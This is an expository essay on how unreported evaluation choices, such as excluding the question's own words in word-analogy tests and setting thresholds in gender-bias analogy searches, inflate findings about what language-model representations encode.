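# How hidden evaluation choices inflate striking findings about model representations

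## How a score becomes a claim about a representation

A neural network that works with language turns each word into a list of numbers, called a representation, and does all its further computing on such lists. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to work out what representations contain, and they have reported finding word analogies, grammar, the truth or falsehood of sentences, and a great many concepts that people have names for. Each report rests on a score, such as an accuracy or a correlation, and the score depends on how the researchers took the measurement. Parts of that procedure are defaults that nobody mentions next to the headline claim. A default of this kind is a hidden evaluation choice if it changes the result.

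### Vectors and ways of studying them

A vector is a list of numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the centre of the sheet to that point. Three hundred numbers fix a point in a space that nobody can draw, but the same geometry applies. A word embedding is the vector that a model stores for a word, and it is the same wherever the word appears. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues trained embeddings on about six billion words of Google News text by having a simple network predict either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Later language models also start from stored embeddings but then change them layer by layer, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money get different vectors. A vector computed inside a layer is called an activation. In a transformer,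 the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer adds its output to a running total. The activation after layer ten is therefore the starting embedding plus everything those ten layers have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

To compare two vectors, researchers most often use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the arrows and ignores their lengths:

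$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

To compute the cosine similarity of two vectors, we multiply their matching coordinates, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For v = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as v but points the same way, so its similarity to v is exactly 1. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to v, so its similarity to v is 0. A vector pointing the opposite way from v would have a similarity of −1.

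Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives an offset, the arrow from the second word to the first. If woman minus man and queen minus king give nearly the same offset, that offset is a candidate for a concept, something like "female". The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea. Under it, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ, and the dot product of φ with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding φ to the activation should then shift the model's behaviour toward that concept. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts that no single direction captures.

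The simplest candidate direction is a coordinate axis. A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer's activation. It would be easy to label if its value were high at the word "blue" and near zero everywhere else, and easier still if changing that value moved the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are harder to label. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and affects behaviour connected with each of them. One hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has coordinates, so the concepts have to share coordinates. But polysemantic neurons can also arise when the layer has enough coordinates for every concept.

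A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's representations. To probe for part of speech, for example, a researcher runs sentences with labeled words through the model, saves the activation at each word, and trains the classifier on some of the pairs of activations and labels. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest result. The score is the probe's accuracy on the remaining pairs. High accuracy means that a classifier trained with labels can recover the property from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the property, because later layers may ignore it.

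A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and its decoder D multiplies each non-zero entry by that entry's own direction and adds up the results. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

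which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z. The researcher sets λ, and with it the trade between accurate reconstruction and a short sum. Each entry of z is a latent. To say what a latent stands for, a person or another language model looks at inputs on which it has high values and writes a description.

### The argument that most findings share

An offset, a neuron, a probe and a latent have little in common as pieces of mathematics. The reasoning that leads from each of them to a published claim is nearly always the same:

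- **Premise 1.** The representation gets a high score on some measure.
- **Premise 2.** It would have got a low score if it lacked the property.
- **Conclusion.** The representation has the property.

Papers report premise 1 in a table and usually leave premise 2 unstated, though the conclusion depends mostly on premise 2. That premise demands what philosophers of science call severity. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, requires of evidence both that the hypothesis fits the data and that it probably would not have fitted so well if it were false. A test is severe if it meets the second condition. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) applies this requirement to neural networks as a question for researchers: if the mechanism were absent, how likely is it that this method would show that?

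Premise 2 can hold to different degrees, which affects how much evidence a high score provides. Suppose a measure gives a high score to 95 of every 100 representations that have the property. If it also gives a high score to 10 of every 100 that lack the property, a high score is 9.5 times as likely with the property as without it. If it gives a high score to 90 of every 100 that lack it, the ratio drops to about 1.06, and a high score is almost no evidence of the property, even though the paper may report the same score in both cases.

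Hidden evaluation choices undermine the inference from the score to the property, but they typically leave the score itself reproducible. Rerunning the code is therefore a poor way to find them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and other methods return plausible findings even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

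Many Bayesian statisticians oppose Mayo's requirement because they accept the likelihood principle, which says that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable the data are under the rival hypotheses. On this view, it doesn't matter whether someone thought of a hypothesis beforehand or built it afterwards to fit. Premise 2 mostly survives this disagreement. If a measure gives high scores whether or not the property is present, a high score is about equally probable either way, so a Bayesian will also conclude that it proves little. The two sides still disagree about whether it matters how many hypotheses a researcher tried before reporting the one that worked. Mayo thinks it matters a great deal, because a researcher who may keep looking has a good chance of finding an impressive fit even when there is nothing to find.

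If premise 2 fails, the representation may well still have the property, but the score is no longer a reason to think so. The claim then needs other evidence, such as an experiment that tests whether changing the representation changes the model's behaviour.

### Where a choice enters

Some measures pick an answer from a set of candidates that the evaluator allows. Narrowing this set can raise the score without any change to the vectors. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, grants that a person solving an analogy would also rule out certain silly answers. But when a programmer builds those exclusions into the solver, its success is weaker evidence about the geometry of the space.

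The choice of comparison also affects how striking a score seems. An accuracy of 80% looks impressive next to the 50% expected from coin-flipping, but much less so next to the 78% that a classifier gets from word frequencies alone (these figures are also invented). In an example Mayo borrows, one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it gives almost no support to the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white, because every other percentage above zero remains possible. Likewise, beating chance refutes only the hypothesis that the classifier is guessing. Stricter comparisons include control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones, and null models, where the same analysis is run on a system known to lack the property.

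A description of a neuron or a latent depends on which inputs someone chose to look at. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns of an illusion of understanding when researchers check an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it. It also asks which of the structures researchers find are surface patterns in the input, which are part of the model's processing, and which are best attributed to the researchers' own minds. Automating the checks does not settle this. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in public evaluation data that can inflate the scores of automatically written explanations.

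The same result can look large or small depending on the scale used to report it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for circuits, which are sets of internal connections that are supposed to produce a behaviour. Two circuits for the same behaviour, found under different settings, shared on average 14% of the connections that appeared in either. That overlap looks small as a percentage but large relative to chance, since it is 45 times what random circuits of typical size would share (about 0.3%). Mahale reports both figures and adds that beating chance at this scale is not evidence of much.

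The wording of the claim is the last place where a finding can be inflated. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a model's activations at some layer predict its refusals, a researcher is justified in saying that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there, still less that the layer computes it. Even the claim that changing the activations changes the refusals requires an experiment that changes them. The field's vocabulary makes it easy to overclaim. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" for any subspace of a representation, meaningful or not, while Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that both predicts a concept and affects behaviour connected with it. A headline announcing a "feature for honesty" could therefore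 rest on very different amounts of evidence.

### What makes a choice hidden

Not every unreported setting matters. Mahale varied seven settings of a circuit search, taking every option from a published implementation, and translated each resulting circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it spreads. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a statement, and two combinations picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late ones. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced the disagreement to 59%, while fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, left it at 73%. The metric was the most influential of the seven settings in this experiment, and leaving the seed out of a paper would have withheld almost nothing.

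Nobody in that experiment cheated. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but a hidden choice can be perfectly defensible, and the researcher who makes it may never have noticed an alternative. Psychologists call this problem undisclosed flexibility. An analyst who is free to choose among reasonable procedures, and does not say which ones were tried, can present almost anything as significant. Mayo's broader term, biasing selection effects, also covers choices that make severity impossible to assess. Hidden choices often have this effect, so Premise 2 might be true but the reader has no way to check it.

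Unlike a hidden choice, a coding error makes a program do something its authors did not intend. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) reports one in a paper on social bias in word embeddings. That paper's researchers had meant to ask what goes with "caucasian" as "criminal" goes with "black", but they accidentally reversed the query. Once someone spots such an error, everyone agrees that it needs correcting, but there may be no agreed correction for a hidden choice.

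Stating a limitation makes an evaluation choice visible to readers. Mahale ends the abstract by saying that the study covers one model and one task and that nobody has tested the conclusion at larger scale. Mahale also recalculates the main result under ten other ways of sorting circuits by size, including one that drops size altogether, so readers can see how much the author's own sorting contributes. Most readers would miss these facts if they appeared only in an appendix.

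In the field's best-known example, Mikolov and colleagues wrote in their introduction that subtracting the vector for man from the vector for king and adding the vector for woman gives a result closest to the vector for queen. Later in the paper, they add in parentheses that the search discards the words in the question. When Nissim and colleagues lifted this input-exclusion rule, the answer was king. The original paper and several later ones describe the rule, but Nissim and colleagues judged that it was not common knowledge even within the field, and readers who have seen only the famous equation have no reason to suspect it.

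## Excluding the input words from word analogies

The equation about kings and queens is one case of the vector offset method, which answers questions of the form "a is to a\* as b is to what?" In man : woman :: king : ?, a is man, a\* is woman, b is king, and the expected answer, b\*, is queen. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, added the first pair's offset to the third word and looked for the word in the vocabulary V with the highest cosine similarity to the result:

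$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in V} \; \cos(x,\; b + a^* - a)$$

Here arg max stands for the word x that makes the cosine largest. The method needs a search because b + a\* − a almost never lands exactly on a word. The input-exclusion rule changes only the set of words that x may come from:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in V \setminus \{a,\, a^*,\, b\}} \; \cos(x,\; b + a^* - a)$$

That paper prints the unrestricted formula and mentions no rule. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, define V as the vocabulary without the three question words. They also named the method 3CosAdd, because for vectors of length 1 it amounts to maximising a sum of three cosines:

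$$\cos(x, b) - \cos(x, a) + \cos(x, a^*)$$

So the solver wants a word that is similar to king, similar to woman and unlike man. Levy and Goldberg noticed that one large term can dominate this sum. Asked London : England :: Baghdad : ?, 3CosAdd returned Mosul instead of Iraq, because Mosul is so similar to Baghdad. Their alternative, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides instead:

$$\frac{\cos(x, b)\,\cos(x, a^*)}{\cos(x, a) + 0.001}$$

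For embeddings, the formula uses cosines rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the 0.001 in its denominator prevents division by zero. It gave Iraq as the answer.

A small example with invented numbers shows what the rule does. Suppose the cosine is 0.60 within each pair (man and woman, king and queen), 0.40 between man and king, 0.45 between woman and queen, and 0.25 for the two remaining combinations. The scores are then:

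| Candidate | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|
| king (b) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| queen (b\*) | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| woman (a\*) | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| man (a) | 0.00 | 0.56 |

With the rule, both methods return queen. Without it, 3CosAdd returns king, which gets a full 1.00 for its similarity to itself.

### Results with every word allowed

The standard test for these solvers is the Google analogy set, which Mikolov and colleagues published with their embeddings. It has 8,869 semantic questions, about relations such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 syntactic ones, about forms such as plurals and comparatives. The researchers listed word pairs by hand and combined them into questions, so a list of 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected word exactly, so synonyms count as mistakes.

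Linzen tested this set on three embedding spaces made with word2vec, the software that Mikolov's group released. All three were trained on the same web text and Wikipedia articles, but with windows of two, five or ten neighbouring words on each side. Without the rule, 3CosAdd returned b in 93% of cases and a\* in 5%, and it never returned a. The right answer and all other words in the vocabulary together made up the remaining 2% or so.

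Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, got a similar result with GloVe, another popular set of embeddings, on a harder test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Across all four broad types of relation, the input word b was the most likely output, and the right answer was about as rare as the input word a.

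Nissim and colleagues compared the two versions directly, using the Google News embeddings and the Google analogy set:

| Method | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | .74 | .21 |
| 3CosMul | .75 | .47 |

For 3CosAdd, the rule accounts for 53 of the 74 percentage points. The two methods are one point apart with the rule and 26 points apart without it, probably because multiplication gives less weight to king's perfect match with itself, as in the invented example above. These figures weight each question equally. Weighting each category equally instead changes them little, with 3CosAdd falling from .71 to .21 without the rule and the multiplicative method from .73 to .45.

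The .21 differs from Linzen's 2%, even though both come from 3CosAdd on the same questions, most likely because the embeddings differ. Either way, a reader can't apply one standard correction to old analogy scores, because the effect of excluding the input words depends on both the vectors and the formula.

### Why b beats b\*

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out algebraically when the unrestricted solver goes wrong. Write the two offsets as o_a = a\* − a and o_b = b\* − b, and suppose that every word vector has length 1. The solver prefers b\* to b if the point b + o_a has the larger dot product with b\*:

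$$(b + o_a)\cdot(b^* - b) > 0$$

Since b\* − b is o_b, the left side expands to b·o_b + o_a·o_b. The term b·o_b equals b·b\* − b·b, which for unit vectors is cos(b, b\*) − 1. So the condition becomes:

$$o_a \cdot o_b > 1 - \cos(b, b^*)$$

For queen to rank above king, the dot product of the two offsets has to exceed the cosine distance between king and queen. In the invented example, o_a·o_b is 0.45 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.35, and the distance is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Queen falls short by 0.05, the gap in the table. Vectors of unequal length add one more term, which Fournier and colleagues found to be small in practice.

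An angle is easier to picture than a dot product. The squared length of o_b is 2 − 2cos(b, b\*), so the right side of the condition is half of that squared length. If man and woman are as similar to each other as king and queen are, the two offsets have the same length, and dividing both sides by its square leaves:

$$\cos(o_a, o_b) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The offsets must therefore point within 60 degrees of each other. Those in the invented example are about 64 degrees apart.

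Real offsets are usually much further apart. In the Google News vectors, Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of .295 between two offsets of the same relation for inflections such as student : students, an angle of about 73 degrees. Across six embeddings and four broad types of relation, the highest average for any combination was .357. Individual questions can still meet the threshold, but with averages this low, it is unsurprising that most don't.

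The same algebra suggests why b is returned so much more often than a\*. Subtracting the 3CosAdd score of a\* from that of b leaves cos(a, a\*) − cos(a, b), so king scores higher than woman whenever man is more similar to woman than to king. The related words in a pair are probably usually more similar to each other than to the first word of another pair.

Rogers and colleagues proposed a different reason why b is the closest word, which is that the offset between a and a\* is typically too small to carry b to another word. Fournier and colleagues reject this because an offset of the same relation is long enough to take b to b\*, and they found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding o_a moves the point far from b, but into a region with no words nearby, so b is still the closest.

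Once the rule removes b, the angle between the offsets no longer has to be below 60 degrees. The correct answer, b\*, only has to score higher than the remaining words in the vocabulary, and if it is the nearest neighbour of b, it can do so even when the offsets are barely aligned.

### How much the neighbours explain

Linzen tested this with solvers that keep the exclusion rule but alter or discard the offset. ONLY-B ignores the first pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b. IGNORE-A returns the word closest to a\* + b. ADD-OPPOSITE subtracts the offset instead of adding it, so for the king question it computes king + man − woman.

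On plurals, ONLY-B scored .70. ADD-OPPOSITE went the wrong way and still scored .45. A high score on plurals thus tells us mainly that banana and bananas are close together. Superlatives are better evidence, because the baselines did poorly on them and the full method didn't. Subtracting the margins that Linzen reports from the 3CosAdd scores gives these overall accuracies:

| Window | 3CosAdd | IGNORE-A | ONLY-B |
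|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | .53 | .12 | .11 |
| 5 words | .60 | .31 | .24 |
| 10 words | .58 | .32 | .25 |

The space with the lowest analogy accuracy offers the most evidence of consistent offsets, because its neighbours explain the least of that accuracy.

Linzen also reversed the questions, so that Chicago : Illinois :: Sacramento : ? became Illinois : Chicago :: California : ?. Reversal flips both offsets and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so accuracy would stay the same if the test measured only that angle. Accuracy fell by .11 on average, and by more for common capitals (.90 to .53) and American cities (.69 to .17). Part of the fall for cities arises because a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. But a country has one capital, so this doesn't explain the fall for capitals. Across categories, the change in 3CosAdd's accuracy correlated at .72 with the change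 in ONLY-B's, so a large part of what reversal changed was how densely other words surrounded the starting word.

The opposite experiment keeps the direction and ignores the neighbourhood. Levy and Goldberg did this with PairDirection, which picks the word x for which x − b points most nearly the same way as a\* − a. With their own word2vec embeddings, accuracy on the Google set dropped from 62.7% under 3CosAdd to 14.5% under PairDirection. For the king question, PairDirection tends to find something feminine that need not be royal. A third test, SemEval, supplies a short list of related word pairs to rank, so the method doesn't have to find a nearby word itself. There, PairDirection beat 3CosAdd by 44.8% to 38.5%.

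*On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (Montalvão, 2022) measures in bits how much nearness to b and the offset each contribute. Picking one word out of 400,000 takes about 18.6 bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. On average over the Google categories, knowing that the answer lies near b supplied 15.3 bits, and adding the offset supplied another 1.8. The offset added only half a bit for plurals but 5.1 bits for superlatives, where it raised estimated accuracy from 1.3% to 46.6%. For the lexicographic relations in BATS, such as synonyms and antonyms, adding the offset reduced the information by one bit.

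Montalvão concludes that proximity matters much more than analogy. But this comparison slightly undervalues the offset, because it credits proximity with ruling out hundreds of thousands of words that nobody would consider. Only about 3.3 bits of uncertainty remain before the offset is applied, and the offset removes more than half of them. For the capitals of common countries, 1.7 bits is the difference between 25.5% and 80.2%.

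### Is the rule legitimate?

Excluding the input words is reasonable in a program meant only to complete analogies. As Linzen grants, a person wouldn't answer "king" either. But the exclusion is a problem when researchers use the program's accuracy to measure the vectors, because part of that accuracy comes from the programmer's knowledge of the task.

The rule removes only three words from a vocabulary of perhaps hundreds of thousands, so guessing still gets almost nothing right. That is a more technical defence of the rule, but the three words aren't a random sample. They include the one the solver would otherwise return nine times out of ten, and the solver's next choice is often a close relative of b, which in many categories is the expected answer.

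The appeal to human behaviour is also weaker than it seems, because people sometimes answer with a word from the question. Rogers and colleagues give the example snow : white :: sugar : ?, where the answer is white but the rule forbids it. They blame such questions for an odd dip in accuracy on BATS among the questions where a\* and b\* are most similar. Nissim and colleagues add verbs such as split, whose past tense is the same word, and Singapore, which is its own capital. In queries such as man : doctor :: woman : ?, the rule also excludes doctor.

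BATS contains enough questions whose correct answer is one of the input words that excluding those words lowers some scores. On its encyclopedic relations, which include countries and their languages and things and their colours, four of the six embeddings that Fournier and colleagues tested did slightly better without the exclusion rule. For example, the score for the stored token embeddings of BERT, an early transformer language model, rose from .041 to .073. The rule generally inflates scores, but because it sometimes lowers them, readers can't correct for it by subtracting a bias in one direction.

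Allowing the input words as answers doesn't fix the test either. The unrestricted version requires offsets to be within about 60 degrees of each other, a threshold with no basis in language. A space with a real but weaker regularity could therefore score near zero without the exclusion rule, while a high score with the rule may come from neighbours alone.

### Measuring the regularity without the test

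By 2020 it was well established that the analogy test was flawed, but much less clear whether the regularity it was meant to detect was absent. Critics of word analogies often did not distinguish the two claims. To separate them, Fournier and colleagues measured the offsets directly. Their method did not search for a nearest word, so it needed no rule about which words to allow.

Their offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of all pairs in a relation. If o_i is the offset of pair i and there are N pairs, counting each combination of two pairs once gives:

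$$\text{OCS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(o_i, o_j)$$

A positive OCS does not prove that the relation has a direction. Suppose all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another. Every arrow from a country to a capital then points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing. The OCS would be positive even if the space did not record which capital belongs to which country.

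The pairing consistency score (PCS) deals with this by shuffling. Fournier and colleagues kept the first words of a relation in place, reassigned the second words at random while avoiding true pairs, and computed the cosines between the resulting offsets. They did this 50 times for each relation. The PCS is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between true offsets exceeds a randomly chosen cosine between shuffled ones, averaged over the 50 shuffles. It is 0.5 if the correct pairing makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of cosines separate perfectly. (Researchers who train probes use a related control with random labels.)

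The scores below are for the Google News vectors on BATS. The mismatched pairs take their first words from one relation and their second words from a relation of a different type, so no relation connects them.

| Type of relation | Example | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without | OCS, true pairs | OCS, mismatched pairs | PCS, true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | student : students | .686 | .099 | .295 | .175 | .851 |
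| Derivational | home : homeless | .158 | .005 | .156 | .173 | .679 |
| Encyclopedic | Athens : Greece | .198 | .203 | .198 | .223 | .559 |
| Lexicographic | sofa : couch | .063 | .006 | .031 | .134 | .539 |

For three of the four types, the mismatched pairs had more parallel offsets than the true ones, so parallel offsets alone are very weak evidence of a relation. The mismatched pairs had a PCS of .500, as expected, while the true pairs scored above .5 for every type.

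So the embeddings do encode some relations as directions, but how strongly depends on the type of relation. The inflectional score of .851 is a clear positive result. The encyclopedic score of .559 means that the true offsets were the more parallel ones only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. But that score is an average over ten relations, including the male and female pair that made the method famous, and some of them may be encoded strongly even though the average is low.

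A relation with an average cosine of only .295 can still be very detectable. Each offset combines a component shared across the relation with a larger one specific to the two words. The analogy test always relies on a single pair, such as man and woman, which gives a poor estimate of the shared component. Averaging over all 50 pairs cancels much of what is specific to each. A formula in the paper's appendix implies that an OCS of .295 corresponds to an average cosine of about .56 between the individual offsets and their mean direction. Averaging itself raises this figure somewhat, since even 50 unrelated offsets would reach .14.

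The better measurement also changes which embeddings score well. Numberbatch, which is built from text and a hand-built graph of general knowledge, scored .360 on inflections in the standard test, far below word2vec's .686, but its PCS of .924 was the highest of the six embeddings. This weakens another defence of the rule, that it is harmless for comparing embeddings as long as everyone applies it.

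### Theory and newer tests

If the regularity is real, its most likely cause is the pattern of which words appear near which. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) examines an old conjecture that an analogy holds if swapping a for a\* changes the probability of every neighbouring word by the same factor as swapping b for b\*. Levy and Goldberg had already found that neural training isn't essential. They built long vectors directly from counts of neighbouring words, and with 3CosMul these scored 68.2% on the Google set, against 66.7% for word2vec (both with the input words excluded).

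Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the regularity from a simple model. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Embeddings then come from the pointwise mutual information of two words, which is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Taking the logarithm turns a product over attributes into a sum, and each attribute contributes its own direction to the vectors. With only these two attributes, and strengths s₁ for royalty and s₂ for gender, the four embeddings in the simplest case are:

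- man: 2(1, −√s₁, −√s₂)
- woman: 2(1, −√s₁, +√s₂)
- king: 2(1, +√s₁, −√s₂)
- queen: 2(1, +√s₁, +√s₂)

The offsets woman − man and queen − king both equal (0, 0, 4√s₂), so their cosine is 1 and king − man + woman equals queen exactly. The solver doesn't need to exclude the input words to find queen. If the embedding keeps only the first two coordinates, king and queen become the same point, and the solver can't distinguish them.

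Real vectors fall far short of a cosine of 1, so the model leaves a lot out, as Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge, citing words with several meanings, such as bank. But it does explain the surprising observation that analogies still work after one deletes every direct co-occurrence of the paired words, such as king with queen. When Korchinski and colleagues did this to Wikipedia counts, accuracy hardly fell. The direction comes from the thousands of other words that co-occur with royal or female words. Their definition of accuracy uses a search of the whole vocabulary and doesn't mention the input words, so anyone comparing their Wikipedia figures with older ones should first check whether the code excludes them.

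A model trained on artificial data can come close to the ideal. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports results on analogies between short sequences of digits, such as 3 1 0 is to 3 5 0 as 2 1 7 is to 2 5 7. The right sequence ranked first 99.2% of the time. Limiting the candidates to sequences that appeared in the evaluation questions was another choice about which answers to allow. Even so, a neighbourhood effect alone seems unlikely to produce a figure that high, because the questions changed up to three positions at a time.

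Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, asked 390 participants to rate how well 4,048 completed analogies preserved the relation. Completions that fitted b + a\* − a better in GloVe space got higher ratings. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths had earlier found that when people produce their own answers, plain similarity to nearby words predicts those answers better than the offset does. People may therefore rely on similarity to nearby words when they produce answers and on something more like the offset when they judge them. This supports the offset as a description of good analogies, but it makes people's own answers a less obvious model for the solver.

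Large language models still have this problem. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China on activations, and when the nearest word was wrong, it was often one of the three inputs. Accuracy on capitals and family words rose when the activations were first projected onto a subspace drawn from 80 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. On capitals, the arithmetic was then as accurate as the model itself when given five worked examples. The decomposition by Fournier and colleagues suggests that the projection might help by removing what is peculiar to each word, which brings the offsets closer to parallel, so that the right answer can rank above b without a rule excluding the input words.

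## Analogies as evidence of social bias

The input-exclusion rule removes three wrong answers in Athens : Greece :: Tokyo : ?, but in man : doctor :: woman : ? it removes doctor, which is arguably the answer a space free of gender stereotypes should return. The solver computes doctor − man + woman and must then return some other word, whatever the vectors are. An answer other than doctor is therefore not in itself evidence of bias. The particular word returned might be evidence, but it depends on several further choices.

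Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, made such questions famous. They wrote that the Google News embeddings "will offensively answer" the question in their title with homemaker. Their appendix mentions that the usual solver may not return the word it started from, because that word would often be the closest. Nissim and colleagues lifted the restrictions for three well-known questions:

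| Question | 3CosAdd and 3CosMul, with the rule | Without it | Bolukbasi method, original limits | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

Without the rule that excludes a question's own words from the possible answers, 3CosAdd and 3CosMul return the occupation itself every time. With the rule, "he is to doctor as she is to" gives nurse, while "man is to doctor as woman is to" gives gynecologist. Nurse looks like a stereotype about who does which job, but gynecologist may only reflect whom gynecologists treat. Bolukbasi and colleagues report nurse for he and she and for father and mother. Their questionnaires use the version with man and woman as an example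 to show crowd workers what a stereotype is.

### Generating pairs instead of answers

The last two columns of the table come from a different method, which Bolukbasi and colleagues designed to find whole pairs. It takes she and he as a seed and scores every pair of words x and y:

$$S(x, y) = \begin{cases} \cos(\text{she} - \text{he},\; x - y) & \text{if } \|x - y\| \le \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

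A pair scores well if its offset is nearly parallel to she − he. The threshold δ keeps the two words close together. Bolukbasi and colleagues set it to 1, which limits the angle between vectors of length 1 to 60 degrees. Without a threshold, the best feminine partner for the vast majority of words would be "her", because "her" is far more feminine than almost any other word.

This method doesn't require anyone to choose "doctor" as a query word, which Nissim and colleagues count in its favour. But it can't produce a neutral pair such as "doctor" and "doctor" either. The offset between a word and itself has no length or direction, so the pair scores 0 in any embedding.

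Bolukbasi and colleagues showed crowd workers the top 150 of the roughly 348 million pairs that can be formed from 26,377 words. Ten Americans judged each pair. By the paper's count, at least five of the ten found 72 pairs appropriate to gender, such as queen : king, and 29 pairs stereotyped, such as sewing : carpentry. But in the ratings printed in the appendix, 29 pairs have six or more votes for stereotype, and 38 have five or more. Lowering the threshold from six votes to five therefore raises the share of stereotyped pairs from 19% to 25%. Both figures describe only the most gendered pairs the search could find, so they don't measure how common stereotypes are in the vocabulary as a whole.

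The 26,377 words are what remained of the 50,000 most frequent ones after Bolukbasi and colleagues dropped long entries and those with capitals, digits or punctuation. Gynecologist ranks 51,839th in frequency and computer programmer 57,255th, so both just missed the cutoff. The pair method could not have produced the analogy in the paper's title, which according to Nissim and colleagues came from 3CosAdd. They also varied the cutoff and the threshold together for man : doctor :: woman : ?, with these results:

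| Threshold δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words or all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

With the 50,000-word cutoff that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, the answer changes from "doctors" to "midwife" as δ rises from 0.8 to 1.0. A question about bias has no agreed answer, so one can't choose the δ that gets the most answers right, as one could on a factual test.

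Even specialists have misread the threshold, which removes only distant words. One sentence in the appendix to Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper describes the words they want as "not semantically similar", the opposite of what the formula selects. An early version of Nissim and colleagues' critique made the same mistake. It said that she : lovely :: he : ? gave brilliant because the threshold had removed magnificent as too close to lovely. The method probably ranked brilliant above magnificent because it ranks pairs by direction, not by closeness. The published version of the critique describes the threshold correctly.

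### Choosing the question and the answer

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, looked for racial and religious bias in embeddings trained on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. Their paper has three versions, which differ only in the analogies, according to Nissim and colleagues.

Because of the coding error described earlier, Manzini and colleagues computed criminal − caucasian + black in the first version, so police was actually the counterpart for black, the opposite of the published claim. The wrong queries still produced examples that looked like the expected bias. Police is presumably close to criminal whichever way the offset points, much as Linzen's backwards offset still solved many plurals. In the second version, the table pairs caucasian with lawful, but the title still uses police.

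To filter the second set, Manzini and colleagues trained five embeddings on the same data and kept the analogies that all five produced. They then reversed each analogy and dropped it if the original word was not among the top ten answers. This filtering is a sensible guard against accidents of training, but it doesn't limit which of the surviving analogies go into the table, and the table gives no ranks.

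Nissim and colleagues looked up the ranks with every word allowed. They couldn't tell which solver the paper had used, so they chose 3CosAdd, which came closest to its results. The middle columns below are from the early version of their critique, and the last is from the published one:

| Reported analogy | Rank of the last word | Rank of the second word, question reversed | Reversed, average of five embeddings |
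|---|---|---|---|
| black : criminal :: caucasian : lawful | 13 | 2 | 2.0 |
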